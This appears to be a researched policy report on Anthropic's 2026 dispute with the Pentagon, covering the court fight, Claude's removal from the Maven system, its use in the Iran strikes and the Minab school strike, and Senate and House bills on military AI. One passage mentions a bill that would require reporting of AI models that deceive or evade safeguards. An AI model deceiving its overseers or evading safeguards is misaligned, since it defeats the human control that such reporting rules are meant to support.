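According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that he skipped the advance notice that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's decision and with precedents of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit. *Hesai* is probably one of those precedents, because on August 19, the day after it came out, Anthropic had sent the judges a letter about a new decision.

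The argument that the majority's decision conflicts with Lin is stronger on due process, where both courts applied the same Constitution, than on the meaning of supply-chain risk, where the majority explained that it was applying a different definition.

The full court had not acted on the petition by November 20 and appears to have issued no order on it since. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts a rehearing based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive branch. Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such panels, but three cases in eight years are a small sample, and a fair estimate would also count the petitions the court denied.

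If the full court agrees to rehear the case, it will normally set aside the panel's judgment while it reconsiders. If it refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

In California, the government's appeal of the March injunction has been on hold. Both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Lin's August decision has largely overtaken that appeal, because a final judgment normally replaces a temporary order. It is unclear whether the government has appealed the August decision. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about free speech or notice, two appeals courts would disagree about the same dispute, making Supreme Court review more likely. According to WIRED, as cited by Bot Mutiny, appeals in the two cases could take years.

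### What Anthropic and contractors may do now

Lin's ruling for Anthropic changed little inside the Pentagon, because section 4713 also covers the systems to which section 3252 applies. The Pentagon said in September that its designation still stood. As of early December 2026, the position is this:

- Anthropic may not supply Claude for Pentagon contracts, either directly or as a subcontractor.
- Anthropic may sell to civilian agencies. They may not cut off Anthropic to carry out Trump's order, but each may still decide for its own lawful reasons that it prefers another model.
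- Military contractors may use Claude for private customers and for other federal agencies. They may also invest in Anthropic or sell it services, because Hegseth's ban on commercial activity has no legal force.
- Military contractors may not use Claude to perform Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon applies this to a contractor's own work on a contract as well as to products it delivers.

The last rule is the hardest to follow because a contractor that wants to keep using Claude needs to separate its Pentagon work from its other work and be able to prove that it did.

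The Pentagon has more freedom to reverse its decision. Under section 4713, an agency "may" exclude a supplier after making the required findings, so the designation permits the exclusion but apparently doesn't require it to be permanent. Hegseth could withdraw the designation without court approval if the two sides agreed on terms.

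## Have developers' terms changed what the military does?

Developers' terms have clearly affected which companies supply the Pentagon and what their contracts say. Evidence that a term stopped, changed or delayed a particular military use is much harder to find. The Pentagon had good reason to cite such a case in court when it defended its designation of Anthropic, yet Judge Lin's account of the dispute mentions no operation that either restriction had held up. That suggests such cases are rare, although the government might have kept one secret.

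### Grading the public evidence

The best evidence that developers' terms constrain the military would be a use of AI that military staff planned and then dropped because of those terms. Several known episodes come close, but in most of them the military got the work done another way, or something other than a contract was the obstacle.

| Episode | What the developer did | What happened to the government's work | Evidence of constraint |
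|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google did not renew its contract | Palantir took over | Weak, because only the supplier changed |
| Missile defense, before 2026 | Anthropic's older contracts ruled it out, according to Emil Michael | Unknown | Unclear |
| CDC prompts, 2025 | Commercial Claude refused them | The agency had to wait for a fix | Strong, but the agency is civilian and the cause was probably training |
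| GenAI.mil, from fall 2025 | Anthropic refused "all lawful uses" | Staff used Gemini, and later ChatGPT and Grok | Good for the loss of one product, weak for the loss of any use |
| Intelligence agencies, 2026 | OpenAI says its classified agreement excludes them | They would need a new agreement to use its models | Moderate, because OpenAI has not published the wording |
| Targeting in Iran, 2026 | Anthropic's terms allowed it if a person decided | It went ahead | None |

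Google's exit from Project Maven is the oldest of these cases and gives the least reason to hope that a refusal will stop a project. Google kept its own technology out, but the military still got AI for the project. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts that Palantir stepped in shortly after Google left and has been the program's main industry partner ever since.

The lack of Claude on GenAI.mil did disadvantage staff who wanted to use it. In September, one US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could replace four hours on government systems. But the official mainly blamed the platform's missing features, such as the ability to build agents, rather than its choice of models.

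The military may also never have attempted the uses that Anthropic prohibited. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News (2026). If he was right, the two restrictions did not stop the military from doing anything it wanted to do.

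On the other hand, a restriction can change what the military does without leaving a record. An officer who read in an older contract that Claude could not be used for missile defense might never have proposed that use. Such an effect would probably be harmful, since Anthropic later offered to allow missile defense.

### Claude in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude during the strikes for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Trump had given the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, so Central Command was not defying his order.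 Fortune (2026) reported that the military was still using Claude a week after the strikes began.

Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley told a Palantir conference in March that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed ways to attack, including which munitions to use.

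Accounts differ on Claude's role in targeting. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) describes Maven as using Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them and match weapons to them. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest. The disagreement may be partly about wording. If a model flags a building and an analyst then adds it to a target list, people could say the model generated a target or that it identified a point of interest.

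*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's total works out to about one target every 86 seconds. Each target could have received more attention than that, because many officers were working at once and had probably prepared many of the targets before the war, but the pace explains why critics doubt that the human review was always careful.

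Anthropic's terms did not block any of this. They forbade lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, and the military said that humans made the final decisions. Dario Amodei did not want to interrupt the work either. Fortune (2026) reported that in early March he said it was a priority that troops not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations". The Pentagon's most restrictive supplier therefore permitted the best-known combat use of a frontier model.

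Claude was not the only model involved. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government acknowledged, in a federal lawsuit over one of Elon Musk's data centers, that it had used xAI's technology to enable strikes on Iran. Even if Anthropic had forbidden all targeting work, the military would have had at least a partial substitute.

### The strike on the school in Minab

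On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International reported that it killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organizations concluded that the weapon was probably a US-made Tomahawk. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). As of September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

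US intelligence listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field.

In September, US media reported that Pentagon investigators, in an unreleased review, had blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). A Chinese-language summary, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying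 data or for spotting flaws in intelligence.

Palantir's denial is compatible with what the investigators reportedly found, because software can work as designed while its users rely on it for a check it does not perform. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war largely did what their makers had programmed them to do. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people, though reviewers who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

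It is still unclear what Claude did, if anything. Maven contains many tools, so evidence about Maven may not apply to Claude. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, but the recommendation could have come from an old database entry that no language model had processed. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot like Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the target. US officials said in March that investigators had examined whether any AI model was to blame. As of October 23, the Pentagon had not published the investigators' findings. That day, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision.

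Even if Claude did process the Minab record, Anthropic's usage policy would probably not have prevented the strike. The policy required human oversight, and a person apparently approved the attack based on an old record. A term requiring staff to check recent images before accepting a target from an AI system would have addressed the error more directly. But it would also have given a supplier a say in how the military chooses targets, and Hegseth had already objected to much less intrusive terms.

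### What Amodei could not find out

In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know exactly what role Claude had played at Minab. He still said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because he thought the military had obeyed the principle that "a human makes the final decision". Amnesty International USA quotes him as saying, more firmly, that "a human made that final call, not Claude".

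The Next Web objected that Amodei could not know whether the military had obeyed the principle if he did not know how it had used the model. This is largely right. Amodei could reasonably have relied on the Pentagon's public statements and its normal procedures for approving strikes, but then he was repeating his customer's assurance, not something Anthropic had checked.

To check for itself, Anthropic would have had to learn whether anything Claude produced reached the target list, who approved the strike, and what that person had looked at before approving it. The Pentagon and its contractors hold those records. The Minab strike was also unusually easy to learn about, because journalists, lawmakers and human rights groups had been investigating it for months. If an agency used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, outsiders would have more trouble investigating because there would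 be no wreckage to photograph.

More access might not have settled the question, because "human oversight" can mean very different things. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, warned that faster targeting could turn human approval into a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who built Project Maven, expressed the same worry at a Stanford workshop: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" As far as the public knows, Anthropic's policy does not specify how long a person must spend on a target or what evidence they must see, so a commander who approved one in ten seconds could plausibly claim to have complied.

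Amodei's lack of knowledge means that Anthropic could not have told whether the military had followed its terms, even after one of the most heavily investigated strikes of the war. It is not evidence that the military broke them.

### Removing Claude

In early March, the Pentagon ordered military offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and they missed the deadline. On September 10, about a week after it passed, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by October 5, according to a BBC report cited by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. 정 attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) noted that nobody had explained why the removal took over a month longer than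 planned.

Some offices moved faster. A Marine Corps colonel said on March 20 that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by September 1, according to a leaked memo reported by TechNews (2026, *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早*).

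Maven shows why the work was slow. Palantir had used Claude to build many of the system's prompts and workflows, according to a Reuters report in ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Prompts that work well with one model may work badly with another, so engineers would have had to retest each one and rewrite some. Michael said in September that they had finished moving Maven "months ago".

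ChatGPT and Grok replaced Claude there. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He may be right, since all these models improved during the year, but he is not neutral, having led the fight against Anthropic.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon granted formal exemptions to the offices that ran late or simply let them miss the deadline. Either way, the military kept using Anthropic for about seven months, through a major war, after calling it an unacceptable threat. The Pentagon chose to take on this burden, since Anthropic never cut off the supply. The military seems to have lost Anthropic's product but can still do everything it used the product for.

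### The government's interest in Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April, citing its hacking ability, but that ability also makes it attractive to agencies that attack or defend computer networks. Breaking Defense noted that by May the NSA was reportedly using Mythos despite the ban. In late August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government was discussing collaboration on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts".

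If the report about the NSA is accurate, the agency's use of Mythos is the clearest known exception to the Pentagon's ban. It would also be an important test of Anthropic's terms, because the NSA collects communications on an enormous scale. Anthropic says it always requires a usage policy, so the NSA presumably accepted one, perhaps including the restriction on mass surveillance that Hegseth had rejected. But the terms are not public, and the agency may have used Mythos only to look for software flaws, which the restriction would not have affected.

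The government has also used its own power over Anthropic's models. In June it imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, citing national security. Anthropic then disabled both for all customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Lawfare later reported that the models returned on July 1.

### Effects on other suppliers

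Anthropic's refusal had its clearest effect on OpenAI's contract. OpenAI added a surveillance ban weaker than the one Anthropic wanted, though Scientific American wrote that OpenAI, under public pressure, had hastily added "the very surveillance guardrails that Anthropic advocated for". The new limit on purchased data changed military practice only if someone would otherwise have used OpenAI's models on such data, and nobody outside the government can tell whether anyone would have. The effect on contract wording seems to have faded quickly, because Google apparently got no binding limit two months later.

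The dispute has probably made it harder for the next developer to refuse the Pentagon's terms, because the Pentagon now has several models in place instead of one and could replace a supplier much more quickly than it replaced Anthropic. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that by April, generals and combatant commanders were calling small AI companies they had previously overlooked.

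The months of work on removing Claude might also make officials more willing to compromise with a supplier they depend on. But they could avoid the same problem by building systems that work with any model, as Hegseth had already ordered in January.

### What secrecy hides

Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether developers' terms work well or not at all. If a military lawyer rejected a surveillance project because of Anthropic's policy, the decision would probably be classified, as would the project if an agency ignored the policy and went ahead. Without knowing how often either happened, nobody can estimate how much the terms constrained the military.

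The disputes that become public are probably a poor sample of all disputes. Anthropic's became public because the talks failed and both sides had reasons to argue their case in the press. A supplier that settled a disagreement quietly, or dropped an objection to keep its contract, would leave little for outsiders to find. Most of the contracts are also secret or heavily redacted.

The Minab inquiry could at least clarify one case. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the inquiry, according to Amnesty International USA. The published version would help answer this question only if it showed which models processed the target and what the person who approved the target saw.

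## Who should set the limits on military AI?

Some people who took sides in the dispute want the president and his officials to set the limits on military AI, while others would give that job to the companies that sell the models or to Congress. The courts did not have to settle that disagreement to decide whether the Pentagon obeyed procurement law and the Constitution when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

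### Leaving it to elected officials

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, the Pentagon's only outside supporter in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business. But he said in August that a company cannot expect to become "embedded in military systems while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He wants "those most accountable to the American people" to define the terms of war.

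This argument applies whether or not Anthropic's two restrictions are wise. If one developer may forbid mass surveillance of Americans, another could forbid the military to use its model to defend a particular ally, a restriction that people who like Anthropic's might strongly oppose. Voters could not remove the executive who made that decision, and the company's next chief executive could reverse it just as freely.

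However, if a company may refuse to sell at all, it seems it should also be able to refuse to sell for one purpose. Pentagon officials, who answer to an elected president, accepted Anthropic's conditions for more than a year. Thayer's point about becoming "embedded" is stronger, but it supports settling terms early and keeping a second supplier ready, not necessarily rejecting every condition.

A more serious objection is that voters can hold officials accountable only for what voters know about. The ACLU and CDT cite secret surveillance programs and the CIA's torture program, whose legal justification the public saw only years later. They also describe "parallel construction", in which officials create a second trail of evidence to hide the surveillance that produced the first, so defendants can't challenge that surveillance in court.

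These examples show that elected officials can escape the accountability that is supposed to justify their authority, but not that a company should have that authority instead. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so its restrictions would not have exposed a secret program either.

### Letting suppliers set terms

In a brief supporting Anthropic, TechNet and three other trade associations argued that technology companies normally sell to the government on their own commercial terms. Since 1994, Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products as far as practicable, partly to avoid the cost and delay of developing their own. The associations wrote that no procurement law lets the Pentagon designate a company a supply-chain risk because of a dispute over such terms. If it could, some companies would decide that government business was not worth the risk.

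This partly answers Thayer, since elected officials wrote the law that favors commercial terms. But an agency may reject terms that do not meet its needs. The associations therefore make a stronger case that the Pentagon should not punish a supplier for its terms than that it should accept them.

In the California case, the free-speech group FIRE (2026) and four other organizations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute, made a constitutional version of the argument. They called Claude "fundamentally expressive" because people at Anthropic chose what it would say and refuse to say. They argued that the Pentagon was demanding that Anthropic change its speech.

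That description fits a chatbot's answer to a political question better than it fits a model that picks out vehicles in drone video. A government that pays for a report can also normally specify what goes in it. The groups have a stronger case against retaliation, because the Pentagon could have changed suppliers without threatening Anthropic's business with other customers.

A buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy elsewhere, but this works badly when there is no ready substitute, as the Pentagon found with Claude. To show how much the designation would cost their members, the trade associations wrote that Claude is not "a plug-in application that a company can uninstall and easily replace". If they are right, Anthropic has considerable power over a customer that relies on Claude.

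The Pentagon eventually found other suppliers whose terms it preferred, so one supplier's restriction may last only until a competitor offers to work without it. Letting suppliers set terms protects their freedom to refuse, but it does much less to protect Americans whose phone records are in a military database.

Former officials also supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs from former civilian heads of the military departments and from former senior national security officials. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, filed another brief with the Institute for Security and Technology. Opposition to the designation extended beyond technology companies and civil liberties groups. But a former secretary could oppose the designation and still think the Pentagon should never have agreed to Anthropic's restrictions.

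### Using what developers know

Dario Amodei's argument about reliability is a narrower reason for suppliers to set limits. On this view, a supplier that restricts a use is telling the customer something about the product that the customer may not know.

The military can also learn about a product by testing it. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In snow, its accuracy fell to 30 percent, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*. These figures aren't for a language model like Claude, but they show how much reliability can depend on field conditions, which the military may understand better than the developer.

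The main objection is that knowing a model's error rate is not enough to decide how many errors are acceptable. A commander might reasonably accept a high risk of error to stop an incoming missile and almost none when choosing targets in a city. Developers' knowledge gives them a good reason, and perhaps a duty, to warn the Pentagon, but a weaker claim to make the final decision.

A law could use developers' knowledge of their models without letting them set the limits on military use. S. 4656, a Senate bill, mentions "materially concerning model behavior", including deception and evasion of safeguards, in what seems to be a list of events that someone would have to report. A developer that discovered such behavior could then report it even if its contract permitted any lawful use.

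### Asking Congress to decide

Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, wants Congress to set the limits. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) says some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide". In October, Allison McManus also called for legislation in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress.

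In June, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies made a more specific request. Their *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged Congress to give members of the armed forces the final decision over lethal autonomous weapons, citing Vice President JD Vance's recent calls to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands. The groups want a human operator to approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

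Congress has a better claim than a company to make these rules because voters elect it. It also debates most laws in public, so a statute would be harder to reinterpret in secret than an internal policy. But the government has done this with a statute before, when it used a secret interpretation of the word "relevant" to collect Americans' phone records.

Congress is also slow. In the defense law for fiscal 2026, it gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the research group LawAI, warned that this schedule might not keep up with AI progress. Within a year of that law, the Pentagon had replaced its main classified model with others.

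Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revise them. This would reduce the danger of obsolete rules, but the protections would disappear if Congress failed to agree on new ones.

### The Senate bills of 2026

Several senators introduced bills on military AI in the months after the Anthropic dispute. All the sponsors below are Democrats except Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* describes Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, and Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout* describes Adam Schiff's. Most of the other details come from Just Security.

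| Bill | Sponsors | Main rules | Exceptions or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Chris Coons and Jack Reed | Testing and certification of autonomous weapons that use AI | Exempts some supervised weapons that the secretary finds "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, unless Congress objects |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Adam Schiff | A designated commander is accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Tests must include a realistic civilian presence. | Bans AI in only some cases involving nuclear weapons and mass surveillance |
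| AI Guardrails Act | Elissa Slotkin | Bans AI from nuclear launches, domestic surveillance, and lethal force without human judgment | The secretary may waive the weapons ban in "extraordinary circumstances" if the system makes no more errors than a trained person |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Kirsten Gillibrand | Bans AI from nuclear launches, surveillance of Americans and most fully autonomous weapons | The Pentagon may delay telling Congress about some high-risk uses |
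| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Mark Kelly | Commanders or operators must understand a weapon's context. The Pentagon must keep records of targeting decisions. | Protects the Pentagon's civilian-harm office but gives it no specific role in AI |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton | The Pentagon must study how AI affects the skills and judgment of its personnel | Deals with the effects on personnel rather than with prohibited uses |

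Just Security found that none of the bills fully defines meaningful human control or settles how much time an operator needs to review a target. This gap is serious because an operator may technically make the decision to strike while doing little to check it. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a New Yorker report that a person using Maven needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it.

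None of these bills appears to have become law on its own. Their best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy bill Congress passes every year.

### What the defense bill would change

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's Republican majority accepted text that largely follows the Coons–Reed bill. The committee also encouraged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

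Section 1647 of the Senate bill would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". They would have to be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" a system's use of force, understand the circumstances in which it operates, and ensure that it complies with the law. The bill would also write Directive 3000.09's review process into law and require the military to keep records of how a system selected its targets. Another section would require the secretary to issue rules that keep a clear human chain of command.

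These provisions are weaker than what ARI and its allies requested. An officer who watches an autonomous weapon and can stop it might satisfy the Senate's definition without approving each target. But the Senate text would still require some human oversight, as Anthropic's restriction on lethal autonomous warfare does.

The committee's version would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. Just Security considers this stronger than Slotkin's ban because the secretary could not waive it. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the text does not directly address the waiver in the current directive, though that waiver covers only the senior review. The Pentagon might therefore still be able to waive the review in an emergency, but not the requirement for human judgment.

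The bill would also bar AI from making any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would ban certain kinds of domestic surveillance, but the Arms Control Association found its protections less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. It is therefore unclear whether the bill would stop an agency from using bought phone records to profile everyone in an American city, which existing law may allow.

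The House bill would mostly tell the Pentagon to write its own rules. Section 1524, from Representative Sara Jacobs, would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and add requirements on human responsibility, testing and record-keeping. Section 1502 would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the House draft for failing to strengthen human oversight.

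The House provision is ambitious in one respect, because the updated policy would also have to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. That would include software that proposes targets for a person to approve, which is much closer to how the military used AI in Iran than fully autonomous weapons are. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said the proposals would mean "some kind of governance" for such systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

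The House passed its bill 216 to 212, largely along party lines, Williams (2026) reported on July 23 in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. The Senate has been slower. On October 15, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with one that only a Senate committee had approved. As of early December, the two chambers do not appear to have passed a compromise. They usually pass one in December or January, and negotiators could drop any of these provisions before then.

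### Supply-chain powers and American companies

No bill introduced in 2026 appears to restrict the Pentagon's use of supply-chain powers against American companies. Slotkin told Pentagon officials that she did not understand "picking a fight" with Anthropic when all the military services were using its technology, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Her AI Guardrails Act deals with three uses of AI but does not address how the Pentagon treats its suppliers.

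The defense bills might add to these powers. In War on the Rocks, a national security website, Field (2026) listed "sourcing prohibitions and supply chain risk frameworks" among the reforms lawmakers were advancing.

Congress could resolve the disagreement between the D.C. Circuit's judges by changing a few words of section 4713 to specify that a supplier must act covertly or deceptively to "manipulate" a product. The Pentagon could then still exclude a saboteur. If a company openly refused a contract term, the Pentagon could buy from another supplier but could not use the section against the company merely for refusing.

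### What a law could do that a contract cannot

When the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven with ChatGPT and Grok, Anthropic's requirement of human oversight no longer applied to the system. A statute requiring such oversight would have applied to all three models. It would also cover open-source models, whose developers may have no contract with the military, and any model the Pentagon builds for itself.

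A law would also be harder for the Pentagon to change. Hegseth can rewrite Directive 3000.09, and a supplier that badly needs the Pentagon's business can agree to weaker terms. Only Congress could repeal a law, and its members would normally have to vote on the change in public.

Perhaps most importantly, Congress can demand information that suppliers don't have. It has already required the Pentagon to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, report every year on lethal autonomous weapons it approves or deploys, and explain any waiver of the directive in writing. The Senate bill would add a central record of AI failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If several units reported that a model mistook the same kind of civilian truck for a missile launcher, the Pentagon could use the record to find the pattern and warn other units before a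 strike killed someone.

None of this guarantees that the Pentagon would obey the law. Courts often refuse to hear challenges to secret programs, so enforcement would depend heavily on members of Congress who are willing to ask questions and withhold money. The Senate bill also relies on the testing office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut, and an understaffed office could approve tests without examining them properly.

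### What a law would leave to contracts

Congress can't sensibly write a reliability limit for every version of every model. But a contract could specify what a developer has tested its model for, require the developer to disclose newly discovered failures, and set a deadline for fixing them. It could also specify who may change a safety filter, how long the Pentagon may keep an old version, and what happens when the two sides disagree.

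The current bills also leave many uses of AI largely to the Pentagon and its suppliers. Just Security notes that they barely address the early stages of targeting, when an analyst may use AI to study people's movements or suggest whom to investigate. The bills also focus on the law of armed conflict and largely ignore human rights law, which applies when the military uses force outside a war, as in its strikes on suspected drug traffickers in the Caribbean and Pacific.

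A supplier might still want stricter limits than Congress had set. For example, it might refuse to let the military use its model in any weapon that fires without a person's approval, even if the law required only that someone be able to stop it. None of these bills appears to specify whether the Pentagon should accept such a term. The two sides would have to negotiate, and under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon could still threaten to designate a supplier that refused to concede.
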